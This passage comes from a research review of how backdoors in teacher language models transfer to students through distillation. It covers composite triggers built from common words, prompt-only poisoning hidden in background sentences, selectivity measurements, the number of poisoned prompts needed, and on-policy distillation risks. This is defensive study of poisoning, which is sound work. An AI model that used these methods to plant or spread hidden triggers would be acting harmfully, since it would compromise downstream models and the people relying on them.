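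The composite trigger transferred much better under similar conditions. With Llama 2 as both teacher and student and Alpaca as the distillation data, the student complied with 25.3% of triggered harmful requests and 5.1% of clean ones. The one older backdoor that was about as strong in its teacher (93.3%, against 96.3% for the composite trigger) had hardly transferred. The comparison is imperfect because the older backdoor's designers planted it through poisoned human feedback instead of ordinary fine-tuning. Still, a strong backdoor in the teacher was clearly not enough to ensure transfer to the student.

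### How single words can carry the signal

The full trigger almost never appears in the student's training prompts, so the student has to learn from prompts that contain part of it. In the teacher's fine-tuning data, the trigger's three words appeared only in poisoned prompts, so each word alone predicted the planted behaviour. The teacher can therefore be expected to shift its probabilities slightly when a prompt contains just one of the words.

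A simple model with invented numbers shows how small shifts could add up. Suppose the planted behaviour is to answer in French, and let $p$ be the probability that the answer starts in French. If each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1 + w_2 + w_3,$$

where $b$ is the value with no trigger words and $w_i$ is the contribution of word $i$ if it is present. Take odds of 1 to 100,000 with no trigger words, so that $b \approx -11.5$, and let each word multiply the odds by 100, which adds about 4.6. With one word, the teacher starts in French about once in 1,000 answers. With two, it does so about 9% of the time, and with all three about 91%.

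A student that learns the effect of each word separately will answer in French when it sees all three, even if they never appeared together in its training data. Logit distillation teaches these separate effects well because the teacher's probabilities show the hundredfold increase every time one of the words appears. Real models may not add up the effects this exactly, and De Muri and colleagues didn't measure whether theirs do.

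They tested whether single words matter by removing every Alpaca example that contained a trigger word, distilling a student on the rest, and then putting the removed examples back in stages. Transfer grew steadily with the share of examples containing at least one of the words, both for harmful answers and for French ones.

In a second version, they first put back the examples with all three trigger words, then those with two, then those with one. Most of the transfer came from the one-word examples, probably because there are so many of them. This matters because 128 examples contain the full trigger, so Alpaca was not strictly free of triggered prompts. The order may have favoured the one-word examples, since students saw them only after all the others. Each stage also added training data, but by the published word counts the trigger words appear in at most about 26% of Alpaca, so the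 extra data alone is unlikely to explain the trend.

Further support comes from Mansurov and colleagues, who used the composite design for one of their refusal triggers. After logit distillation on Dolly, where the trigger's words are common, students refused an average of 57.5% of prompts with this trigger, against 22.2% for the three rare triggers. After logit distillation on number lists, where such words are unlikely to appear, the order reversed, with 5.0% for the composite trigger and 11.5% for the rare ones. Two of the rare triggers were numbers, which might have given them an advantage on this data, but the third, a made-up word, also averaged 7.6%. These are mostly single runs, so the reversal could be noise, but the loss of the composite trigger's large advantage is much harder to attribute to noise.

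It is less obvious how a backdoor for harmful answers affects answers to harmless prompts. The student may learn to begin its answers a certain way, though De Muri and colleagues did not test this. Their example of a poisoned answer begins with "Sure", as does a harmful answer from one of their students. If the trigger words make the teacher slightly more likely to begin any answer with "Sure", the student could learn this from answers to harmless requests, such as requests for recipes. Beginning with "Sure" might then lead it to comply with a harmful request.

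### When the attacker guesses the wrong dataset

For their main experiments, De Muri and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher into a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student. They used four public datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), ShareGPT (real conversations with ChatGPT), a set of coding tasks and a set of mathematics problems. They tested for harmful answers with 300 harmful requests and for French answers with 500 ordinary chat requests, and averaged the results over three runs.

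The table shows what happened when the attacker chose the trigger for Alpaca but the developer might use something else. The clean-teacher column gives the rate of harmful answers without the trigger.

| Distillation data | Harmful, triggered | Harmful, clean prompts | Harmful, clean teacher | French, triggered | French, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% | 1.9% | 10% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
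| ShareGPT | 7.8% | 2.2% | 9% | 13.4% | 3.5% |
| Code | 8.9% | 2.3% | 9% | 50.2% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 15.8% | 20% | 10.6% | 0.2% |

In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, De Muri and colleagues write that the backdoor can often transfer even when the attacker has only partial information about the dataset. The French results support this, and they roughly follow how common the trigger words are in each dataset. The shares of examples containing each word add up to about 27% for Alpaca, 33% for code, 11% for ShareGPT and 9% for mathematics, and French transfer was much stronger in the first two. In the mathematics data, the three words never appear together and one of them appears in only seven examples, yet the student still answered in French on 10.6% of triggered prompts. Triggers chosen for mathematics did not transfer well to other kinds of data, where words typical of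 mathematics are rarer.

On the three datasets that the attacker did not expect, the trigger raised harmful answers by only 6 to 8 percentage points, making these students about as harmful as a clean teacher's students are without the trigger. The backdoored teacher had learned to refuse harmful requests firmly when the trigger was absent. Its students seem to have inherited this, and on clean prompts they were safer than ordinary distilled students. The trigger is still a backdoor, but on these datasets it did little more than remove that extra caution.

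The attacker can also prepare for several datasets at once. When De Muri and colleagues drew trigger words from Alpaca, ShareGPT and the coding data together, harmful answers on triggered prompts rose from 7.8% to 59.9% for students trained on ShareGPT, and from 8.9% to 36.9% for those trained on code. For students trained on Alpaca, they fell from 23.9% to 16.9%. But the test prompts now contained every candidate word, which raised the number of inserted words from three to as many as nine, so some of the increase may come from the longer trigger. Adding mathematics to the pool did not increase French answers from students trained on mathematics, which gave them on 0.8% of triggered prompts.

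These figures are also close to a best case for the attacker. To show the worst-case risk, De Muri and colleagues tried several rules for choosing the words and used the one that transferred best for each dataset and behaviour. A real attacker could find the best rule only by distilling students and testing them, a rehearsal the method otherwise avoids.

The developer's training choices also affect how well the backdoor transfers. Across different ways of training a student on Alpaca, success ranged from 11.0% to 78.9% for harmful answers and from 28.1% to 80.5% for French ones. Training had visibly damaged the student that reached 78.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 38% instead of about 60%, and it gave harmful answers to 18.0% of clean requests. De Muri and colleagues call the method robust to such choices because some transfer occurred in every case, but a developer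 could not predict how much.

### How well hidden the French teacher was

De Muri and colleagues argue that the composite trigger makes the teacher's answers unlikely to show signs of the backdoor. Their results for French answers cast some doubt on this. The Llama 3 teacher answered 4.4% of ordinary chat requests in French, compared with 0.2% for a clean teacher. They sampled the distillation answers from the teacher, which at that rate would answer more than 2,000 of Alpaca's prompts in French.

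The rate on Alpaca itself could be lower, but a developer who read even a hundred answers would probably notice a problem at 4%. A rate that high also means that the students may have learned partly from French text in their training data, not only from the teacher's probabilities. Distilling a second set of students on the same answers without the probabilities would separate the two effects.

The harmful-answer teacher was better hidden. Since nearly all of the distillation prompts are harmless, its answers give a developer little reason for suspicion.

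### Other model families

De Muri and colleagues also tried three other teacher-student pairs, with Alpaca as both the expected and the actual dataset. They conclude that the results generalise well across families, especially for French answers. The difference columns below show the triggered rate minus the clean rate, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, triggered | Harmful, clean | Difference | French, triggered | French, clean | Difference |
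|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Qwen | 63.3% | 45.3% | 18.0 | 49.7% | 1.7% | 48.0 |
| Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 25.3% | 5.1% | 20.2 | 62.8% | 1.9% | 60.9 |
| Llama 2 to Mistral | 20.7% | 21.1% | −0.4 | 68.6% | 3.3% | 65.3 |

The conclusion holds for French but not for harmful answers. The Mistral student shows no sign of having inherited the backdoor, and most of the Qwen student's high success rate is not due to the trigger. The trigger still seems to raise Qwen's rate, because a difference of 18 points is too large to attribute to chance with 300 requests.

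Even so, those 18 points may not be specific to the planted words. Any three stray words in a harmful request might make a model with weakened safety training more likely to comply, and De Muri and colleagues did not try other words. They acknowledge that both students became unsafe even without the trigger. The table has no students of clean teachers for these pairs, so it is unclear whether the backdoored teacher caused this or any teacher would have. Llama, in both versions tested, is therefore the only family with a fairly clear transfer of harmful answers.

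For French answers, all three students learned both the behaviour and its condition. The Mistral student had the highest success rate, even though it came from a different developer's model family than the teacher. This route therefore does not require teacher and student to share a base model.

The French rates in the table for the Llama 2 student, 62.8% and 1.9%, are the same as those the paper gives elsewhere for the Llama 3 student, although the two teachers' rates differ. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The Qwen and Mistral students show the same overall pattern, so the conclusion does not depend on these figures.

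French was the easier behaviour to transfer, although De Muri and colleagues regard it as a demanding test because its vocabulary hardly overlaps with that of the English distillation data. Like a refusal, a French opening can show in the teacher's probabilities on any prompt, and safety training doesn't teach a student to avoid French. The French results are therefore good evidence that a trigger condition can pass to a student, but weaker evidence about how easily dangerous behaviour transfers.

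### Conflicting results on rare triggers

De Muri and colleagues attribute the older triggers' failure to their rarity, but in Mansurov and colleagues' refusal experiments, rare triggers seemed to transfer to students through clean data. Sumit and colleagues put triggered prompts into the distillation data in their main experiments, but they also trained students without any.

| | De Muri and colleagues | Mansurov and colleagues | Sumit and colleagues |
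|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Harmful answers | Refusal | Refusal |
| Teacher's success rate | 10% to 93% | 98.5% to 100% | 96% to 100% |
| Student size (parameters) | 7 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.5 to 1 billion |
| Distillation | Logits, Alpaca | Logits, Dolly | Text and logits, Dolly |
| Scoring | Judge model | Judge model | Exact opening words |
| Result with rare triggers | At most 5.7% | 6.5% to 46.0% | Selectivity within 0.004 of zero |

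De Muri and colleagues' finding came from logit distillation, so the difference still needs explaining. Mansurov and colleagues describe it as a finding about text distillation, which would remove the conflict if it were correct.

The triggers can't explain the difference, because both papers tested one of the same triggers, a made-up word from a public collection of backdoors. In De Muri and colleagues' test, the student complied with 0.7% of harmful requests containing the word and 3.0% of those without it. In Mansurov and colleagues' test, the larger Gemma student refused 41.5% of prompts containing it. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the difference either, since Alpaca is about 17 times the size of the Dolly set that the refusal students used.

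The strength of the teachers' backdoors may explain part of the difference. The teacher with the made-up trigger word complied with only 23.3% of triggered harmful requests, while the refusal teachers' backdoors worked almost every time.

A more important difference may be that a stray word or number in a prompt makes it somewhat reasonable for a model to refuse or say that it doesn't understand, but not comparably reasonable to help with a harmful request. So if logit distillation makes a student slightly more likely to refuse in general, the extra refusals should appear first on odd-looking prompts, including those with the trigger. This would look like the transfer of a rare trigger even if the student had learned nothing about that particular word.

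Some of Mansurov and colleagues' figures fit this account. Before any distillation, the two Gemma models refused prompts containing a five-digit number more often than clean prompts, by 2 to 5 percentage points. Distillation may have strengthened this existing tendency.

Sumit and colleagues also planted a refusal and found no transfer without triggered prompts. The apparent contradiction with Mansurov and colleagues may not be real, because Sumit and colleagues counted a refusal only if it began with the exact planted words. Exact matching had missed every refusal by Mansurov and colleagues' students, so Sumit and colleagues' students might also have been refusing in their own words. Even with a judge model, Sumit and colleagues might have found less transfer than Mansurov and colleagues did, because their students were mostly smaller and learned from a mixture of text and logits.

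Each team has part of the setup for a decisive experiment. Someone could plant each behaviour in a separate copy of the same model, using the same rare word, then distil both teachers on the same clean data. A judge model could then score the students on prompts containing the planted word and on prompts containing other odd words. If the refusal student reacted equally to the planted word and the others, it would have inherited a general readiness to refuse rather than the backdoor, and De Muri and colleagues' explanation would stand. If it reacted mainly to the planted word, then even a trigger that never appears in the distillation data could reach a student through the teacher's probabilities.

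## When triggered prompts are in the distillation data

When the distillation prompts are clean, the student has to pick up a rare trigger from a faint signal in the teacher's ordinary answers, and the trigger transfers weakly or not at all. When some of the prompts contain the trigger, the backdoored teacher answers them with the planted behaviour, so the student trains on text that pairs the trigger with that behaviour.

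### How triggered prompts could get there

Developers usually take their prompts from existing collections. Sumit and colleagues consider a developer who gathers some of the data from sources an attacker can influence. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, add that a model's publisher might supply a dataset with the model. In both cases the attacker controls the teacher and a small share of the prompts, but does not write the answers.

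Poisoning only the prompts is harder to notice than poisoning a set of questions and answers, because the data contains no bad answers for a reader to find. The teacher produces them later, when the developer runs it on the prompts. Fu and colleagues also make the trigger inconspicuous by placing an uncommon English word in a sentence of irrelevant background, such as a remark about something lying on a nearby table.

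The developer can still check the teacher's answers. In Sumit and colleagues' main experiment, about 150 of 3,000 answers are the same refusal, so a search for duplicates would find them immediately. Planted answers that differ from one another would be harder to find this way.

Text distillation is enough to pass on a backdoor once the planted answers are in the data. Fu and colleagues planted a backdoor for harmful answers in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and distilled it into a clean copy of the same model, with the trigger in 2% of about 9,600 prompts. The student complied with 56.7% of triggered harmful requests and 6.7% of clean ones after text distillation, and with 61.7% and 8.3% after logit distillation. The five-point difference on triggered requests is smaller than the margin the paper gives for either figure. By contrast, only logit distillation had any effect in the refusal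 experiments on clean prompts.

In the published examples, Fu and colleagues' clean prompts keep the background sentence and replace the trigger word with a synonym. The background sentence alone therefore does not explain the result. But they do not report how the students react to other uncommon words, so it is unclear how closely the students' backdoor matches the planted one.

### Measuring selectivity

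Backdoors differ in how specific their triggers are. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested several backdoored models with words other than the planted trigger, and those words also led to harmful answers. By contrast, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a Llama 2 model that repeats a hostile sentence when the prompt opens with a particular marker, but phrases with a similar meaning did not trigger it.

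Sumit and colleagues designed their study around this question, using a rare two-letter string as the trigger and one fixed refusal as the planted behaviour. The teachers were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. The students came from the same families, with 0.5 billion parameters for Qwen and 1 billion for Llama and Gemma.

Half of the teachers were trained with the trigger at a random point between words, and the other half with it always at the end of the instruction. There were three teachers for each family and placement, making 18 teacher-student pipelines. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 3,000 prompts, using a mixture of text and logit distillation. Of these prompts, 150 contained the trigger, placed as in the teacher's training.

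The researchers then tested teachers and students on 120 new instructions. Each instruction came in eight versions: one with the trigger, one with nothing added, and six with other two-letter strings in the trigger's place. They chose these control strings before seeing any of the results for them. Selectivity is the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average refusal rate with the controls:

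$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

Here $A$ is the share of answers that begin with the exact planted refusal when the prompt contains the trigger, and $C_j$ is the same share when the prompt contains control string $j$ instead. The score is 1 if a model always refuses on the trigger and never on a control, and 0 if it refuses equally often on both.

For example, the Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of triggered prompts and 51% of prompts with a control string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03.

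Selectivity can show whether a model responds to the trigger itself, which the usual refusal rates on triggered and clean prompts cannot. The Qwen teachers with an appended trigger refused 99.5% of triggered prompts and 0.3% of clean ones, but they also refused 99.0% of prompts that ended in a control string, so their selectivity was only 0.005. They had learned to refuse when any of these short strings came at the end, almost regardless of its letters.

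### Random and appended triggers

The table gives refusal rates averaged over the three teachers or students in each group. The last column is the student's selectivity minus the teacher's.

| Family and placement | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, controls | Student, trigger | Student, controls | Student, clean | Change in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 12.0% | −0.475 |
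| Llama, random | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 8.1% | −0.422 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% | 5.8% | −0.321 |
| Qwen, appended | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% | 4.5% | +0.508 |
| Llama, appended | 100.0% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% | 0.1% | +0.616 |
| Gemma, appended | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% | 1.3% | −0.061 |

All nine students were less selective than their teachers when the trigger was placed at random. When it was appended, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The three Gemma students, whose teachers were already highly selective, changed little (−0.130, −0.136 and +0.083).

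Selectivity can fall because little of the backdoor transfers or because the student refuses more broadly. The Qwen students with random placement are an example of the first. They refused slightly less often on the trigger than on the controls, so they had learned nothing about the trigger itself. But the 150 refusals had made them somewhat more likely to refuse any prompt. They refused 12.0% of clean prompts, compared with 1.5% for students whose data contained no triggered prompts.

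The Gemma students with random placement still refused 79.2% of triggered prompts, so much of the backdoor had transferred. But their refusal rate on the controls rose from 14.1% to 25.5%, so the new backdoor was both weaker and less precise. In the Llama students, both rates fell, and the rate on triggered prompts fell much further.

Distillation made the backdoor more selective, which helps the attacker because it is harder to detect. The Llama teachers with an appended trigger refused 70.6% of prompts with a control string, so a tester who typed a few random letters at the end of a question would soon have noticed something wrong. Their students refused only 5.8% of such prompts but 96.9% of triggered ones. The Qwen students also became more selective, but they still refused almost half of the prompts with a control string.

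The direction of these changes is fairly reliable. Sumit and colleagues trained two more students from each Qwen and Llama teacher, varying which prompts contained the trigger and the order of training, and the changes in all 36 students were in the same direction as those in the table. The exact values are less reliable. Three students of one Qwen teacher had selectivities of 0.447, 0.658 and 0.415, so one student's selectivity is a weak predictor of the next one's.

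### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

A student can acquire a backdoor from triggered examples in two ways. It may imitate how the teacher responds to the trigger, or it may learn from the 150 refusals as it would from any poisoned dataset, in which case the teacher matters only because it wrote them.

To separate these, Sumit and colleagues trained reference students on the same prompts without a teacher. They paired the clean prompts with the original human-written answers from Dolly and the triggered prompts with the planted refusal. For two of the six groups, they also trained text-only students on the teacher's answers without its probabilities. The table compares the students' selectivity.

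| Family and placement | Full distillation | Text only | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | −0.026 | – | −0.012 |
| Llama, random | 0.190 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random | 0.537 | – | 0.098 |
| Qwen, appended | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.013 |
| Llama, appended | 0.910 | – | 0.886 |
| Gemma, appended | 0.805 | – | 0.771 |

Llama and Gemma students learned the appended backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. They refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts after only 150 examples. The Llama teachers' selectivity also seems to have made no difference. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, but all three distilled students scored about 0.91.

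Calling these backdoors inherited is a little misleading, because the student learned its own rule for when to refuse from the refusals in the data, and it made little difference who had written them. The teacher's backdoor was needed only to produce those refusals, since a clean teacher would have answered the triggered prompts normally. An attacker who can publish complete prompt-answer pairs therefore doesn't need a backdoored teacher, and a developer who checks only the teacher would miss this attack.

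The Qwen student with an appended trigger did depend on its teacher. It refused about 10% of triggered prompts without a teacher, roughly the same as for the controls, and 95% with full distillation. The teacher also helped Llama and Gemma students learn a randomly placed trigger.

Sumit and colleagues suggest that an appended trigger is easier to learn because it is in the same position in all 150 examples, which gives the student a consistent signal. A randomly placed trigger appears in 150 different contexts, and a small student may need more help to connect them. Qwen's student may have needed the teacher even for the easier case because it was the smallest. But the families also differ in pretraining and in the ratio of teacher size to student size, so the experiment cannot show that size was the reason.

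### What the teacher's clean answers contribute

In Qwen, the teacher's text contributed more to selectivity than its probabilities did. With an appended trigger, text-only students closed about three quarters of the selectivity gap between having no teacher and full distillation, and they refused 62% of triggered prompts. In Llama with random trigger placement, text-only students closed about half of the gap.

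The text-only and no-teacher students were trained on the same refusal for the triggered prompts, so the other 2,850 answers must account for the difference between the students. This seems odd at first, because those answers are ordinary replies to clean prompts, and the teacher's clean answers transferred almost none of the planted refusal when the data contained no triggered prompts.

Sumit and colleagues' explanation is that a student can imitate another model more easily than it can imitate people. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teachers' text and about 2 on the human answers. A student that fits the ordinary answers easily may have more capacity left for the 150 unusual ones.

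If this is right, the teacher helped the student learn without passing on anything specific to the backdoor. A simple way to test this would be to have a clean teacher answer the 2,850 clean prompts and add the 150 refusals by hand. If the student learned the backdoor just as well, the backdoored teacher's clean answers would have contributed nothing that a clean teacher's answers could not. Sumit and colleagues propose a similar test, in which they would rewrite the human answers in the teacher's style, but they have run neither test.

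### Moving the trigger

A backdoor may depend on the trigger appearing where it did in training. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller trained a sentiment classifier with a trigger at the end of the text. The trigger worked 99.2% of the time at the end but 35.2% of the time at random positions. When they trained with the trigger at random positions, it worked between 64% and 70% of the time wherever they put it. The drop from 99.2% also fits the idea that a trigger without a fixed position is harder to learn.

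Sumit and colleagues tested whether a student's backdoor works in the same positions as its teacher's. For models trained with an appended trigger, they moved the trigger into the middle of the instruction. The Qwen and Llama teachers then refused only 8% to 14% of prompts, while the three Gemma teachers still refused 44%, 84% and 89%.

None of the Gemma students had this wider range. They refused 10% to 14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle and 85% to 88% with it at the end. Gemma students trained without a teacher had the same restriction, refusing 11% to 12% and 77% to 79%. The distilled students had apparently learned where the trigger worked from its position in their own training data.

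Gemma provides most of the evidence for this. In Qwen and Llama, the teacher's backdoor worked mainly when the trigger came at the end of the prompt, and the triggered prompts in the distillation data also had it there, so either the teacher or the data could have shaped the student. A stronger test would, in every model family, use a teacher that responds to the trigger anywhere in the prompt and distil it on data where the trigger appears only at the end.

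Anyone who tested the Gemma students only with the trigger in the middle would have concluded that distillation had removed most of the backdoor. Even small differences in prompt format may matter. Sumit and colleagues used a common format for the test prompts to compare the two trigger positions fairly. In that format, with the trigger at the end, the distilled students of all three families refused about 10 to 12 percentage points less often than in the main test.

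Trigger position matters for only some backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that moving the trigger had very little effect on the models it tested. Sumit and colleagues' randomly trained teachers also responded to the trigger in both positions, so the disagreement may come from how each backdoor was planted.

### How many triggered prompts it takes

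The main experiments used far more triggered prompts than a developer would likely collect by accident. Sumit and colleagues therefore also varied how many triggered prompts the Qwen students received, keeping the total at 3,000 prompts.

| Triggered prompts | Appended, trigger | Appended, controls | Random, trigger | Random, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 60 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 7.9% |
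| 150 | 95.0% | 43.7% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| 300 | 97.9% | 44.4% | 34.9% | 34.3% |

The appended backdoor appeared quite suddenly as the number of triggered prompts increased. With 60 triggered prompts, the students showed almost no sign of it, but with 150 it worked nearly every time. Doubling that number had little further effect.

With random placement, refusals rose steadily and equally for the trigger and the controls. At 300 triggered prompts, the students refused 34.9% of prompts with the trigger and 19.7% of clean ones. The controls show that the students were reacting to stray letters in general. Without the control strings, this 15-point gap would have looked like partial transfer of the backdoor. The refusals that Mansurov and colleagues found after logit distillation on clean data may also have been a reaction to stray letters.

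With no triggered prompts in the distillation data, selectivity was practically zero in all three families and for both placements, so students needed such prompts in their data to produce the planted sentence selectively. Exact matching could have missed refusals that were worded differently. Exact matching is a fairer test for the students in the main experiment, which had seen the planted sentence about 150 times.

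It is unclear whether backdoor transfer depends more on the number of triggered prompts or on their share of the data. In ordinary fine-tuning, the number seems to matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. Adding more clean data had very little effect on the attack's success.

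If distillation works the same way, 150 triggered prompts might be enough even in a corpus of 300,000, or 0.05% of the data. None of these studies tested this. Fu and colleagues' results are compatible with it, since their 2% is about 190 prompts, whereas 2% of Sumit and colleagues' corpus is only 60. But the two papers also used different models, triggers and planted behaviours.

Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal the contamination. The Gemma students had about the same accuracy on MMLU whether or not their data contained triggered prompts.

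### Longer triggers, larger students and other behaviours

Sumit and colleagues also trained Qwen models with a sentence as the appended trigger, a polite request to keep a certain outside circumstance in mind. Distillation made this backdoor less selective, so the gain in selectivity with appended triggers doesn't extend to every trigger. The students refused 96.0% of prompts with the trigger sentence, almost as many as their teachers, but they also refused 56.1% of prompts with one of six control sentences, up from 44.9% for the teachers.

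Three of the control sentences mentioned other circumstances, such as the weather, and the teachers already refused most prompts that contained them. The other three asked for a certain kind of answer, such as a clear explanation. By the paper's figures, the teachers refused about 7% of prompts with these sentences and the students about 27%. Users often add such requests, so they would probably trigger the students' backdoor by accident.

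The students in the main comparison had at most 1 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how larger ones would behave. Sumit and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on data with a randomly placed trigger, and its selectivity was −0.036. However, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A 1-billion-parameter student trained the same way scored −0.011, compared with 0.160 when all of its weights were trained. This suggests that the training method can matter more than size, though each figure comes from a single run.

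Some of the broad refusals in these experiments may simply reflect how readily chat models refuse in general. Fu and colleagues found that triggered prompts can pass harmful answers to students too, even through text alone. However, they trained no students without a teacher, so it is not known whether a couple of hundred harmful examples would have been enough by themselves.

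## On-policy distillation from a backdoored teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student writes all the training text itself, so it has no planted answers to copy. Two studies from 2026 found that a backdoor can still pass to the student. In one, the backdoor transferred more strongly than when the student was trained on text written by the teacher.

### One training step

The student answers a prompt. The teacher then processes the prompt and the answer in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token of the answer. Training makes the student more likely to write tokens that the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and less likely to write those that the teacher gives a lower probability. The slightly changed student then answers the next prompt.

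The loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the positions in the student's answer:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; y \sim p_S^{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y}\sum_{v \in V} p_S^{\theta}(v \mid y_{<n}, x)\,\log\frac{p_S^{\theta}(v \mid y_{<n}, x)}{p_T(v \mid y_{<n}, x)}\right]$$

The symbols are the same as for logit distillation, but each token now counts in proportion to how likely the student is to write it.

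In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the text before it. If the teacher were backdoored and a harmful request contained the trigger, the largest penalties would probably fall on the words that begin a refusal.

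### Why laboratories use it

In on-policy distillation, the teacher can score every token, whereas reinforcement learning, the main alternative, usually gives the student one score for a whole attempt. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 developers, whose student reached 74.4% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. From its own experiments, Thinking Machines estimated that on-policy distillation needed 9 to 30 times less computation than further text distillation.

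According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics and code, then used on-policy distillation to combine them into one student. Such experts are usually versions of the student's own base model. A laboratory that trains its own experts has some control over what is in them, so the risk of a backdoor is greater for developers who use somebody else's model as the teacher.

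### Scoring one token or several

Computing the full loss requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory. Many developers score only the token that the student wrote:

$$r_n = \log p_T(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x) - \log p_S^{\theta}(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)$$

Training makes a token more likely if its score $r_n$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In an example with invented numbers, a harmful request contains the trigger. The student starts its answer with "I", as in "I can't help", with probability 0.95, and with "Sure" with probability 0.01. The backdoored teacher gives these tokens probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9. If the student writes "I", the score is log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9. If it writes "Sure", the score is about +4.5, but this happens only once in a hundred answers.

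*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the negative score for "I" raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. The score therefore doesn't indicate which token should replace "I", and the logit of a token the teacher strongly prefers barely rises if the student gives that token a very low probability.

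The other common shortcut, top-k scoring, compares the two models on several tokens at each position, typically the $k$ tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. With $k = 16$, "Sure" would probably be among them every time, so the student would be trained towards the teacher's probability for "Sure" even when it didn't sample the word. The direct push towards "Sure" is similar on average under both methods, but it comes in rare, large updates with sampled-token scoring and in small, regular ones with top-k scoring.

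### How the trigger reaches the student

The backdoor passes because the teacher scores the same words differently when the trigger is present. Fu and colleagues compare the teacher's probability for a token $v$ on a triggered prompt, $q_T(v)$, with its probability on a matching clean prompt, $q_C(v)$, after the same partial answer:

$$\delta(v) = \log\frac{q_T(v)}{q_C(v)}$$

They then derive how much the trigger changes the training push on that token's logit. Up to a constant that sets the weight of the loss, the change is

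$$p(v)\left(\delta(v) - \sum_{u \in V} p(u)\,\delta(u)\right),$$

where $p$ is the student's distribution. The trigger therefore raises tokens whose support from the teacher grows by more than the average, but the factor $p(v)$ makes the push small for tokens the student rarely writes.

In the example above, assume that the teacher's probabilities on the clean prompt match the student's. The extra push on "Sure" is then about 0.07. If the planted behaviour were instead answering in French, and the teacher gave "La" a probability of 0.9 but the student gave it 0.00001, the push on "La" would be about 0.00014, some 500 times smaller. The push grows as the student becomes more likely to produce the token, so a backdoor could stay invisible for much of training and then emerge quickly.

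An experiment without a backdoor fits this prediction. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) used a Qwen teacher instructed to write only in Spanish. Students learned to do the same in most set-ups, including with reverse KL on text they had not written themselves, but not from on-policy distillation with reverse KL. A backdoor that switches the language might therefore be hard to pass on this way, although De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor passed readily through logit distillation. Neither of the two on-policy backdoor studies tested a language switch.

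### Small numbers of triggered prompts

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, studied the case where a developer uses a teacher to make a student safer. They trained Qwen2.5 teachers with 3 and 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. On average over five sets of harmful requests, the 3-billion-parameter teacher complied with 87.8% of requests with the trigger and 4.4% of those without it. The 7-billion-parameter teacher complied with 94.4% and 1.1%, respectively.

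The students were clean Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. Each trained on 1,000 clean prompts plus 10 to 100 triggered ones, which the paper calls poisoning rates of 1% to 10%. The table shows how many triggered requests each student complied with after eight passes through the data with top-k scoring ($k = 16$). The last column shows each student's highest compliance rate on clean requests across the five runs.

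| Teacher and student | 10 triggered prompts | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | Highest clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 3B | 2.4% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 4.9% |
| 7B to 7B | 1.4% | 49.7% | 82.7% | 66.9% | 74.0% | 0.5% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 39.7% | 98.4% | 1.9% |
| 7B to 3B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 52.3% | 0.5% |
| 7B to 1.5B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 83.7% | 0.2% |

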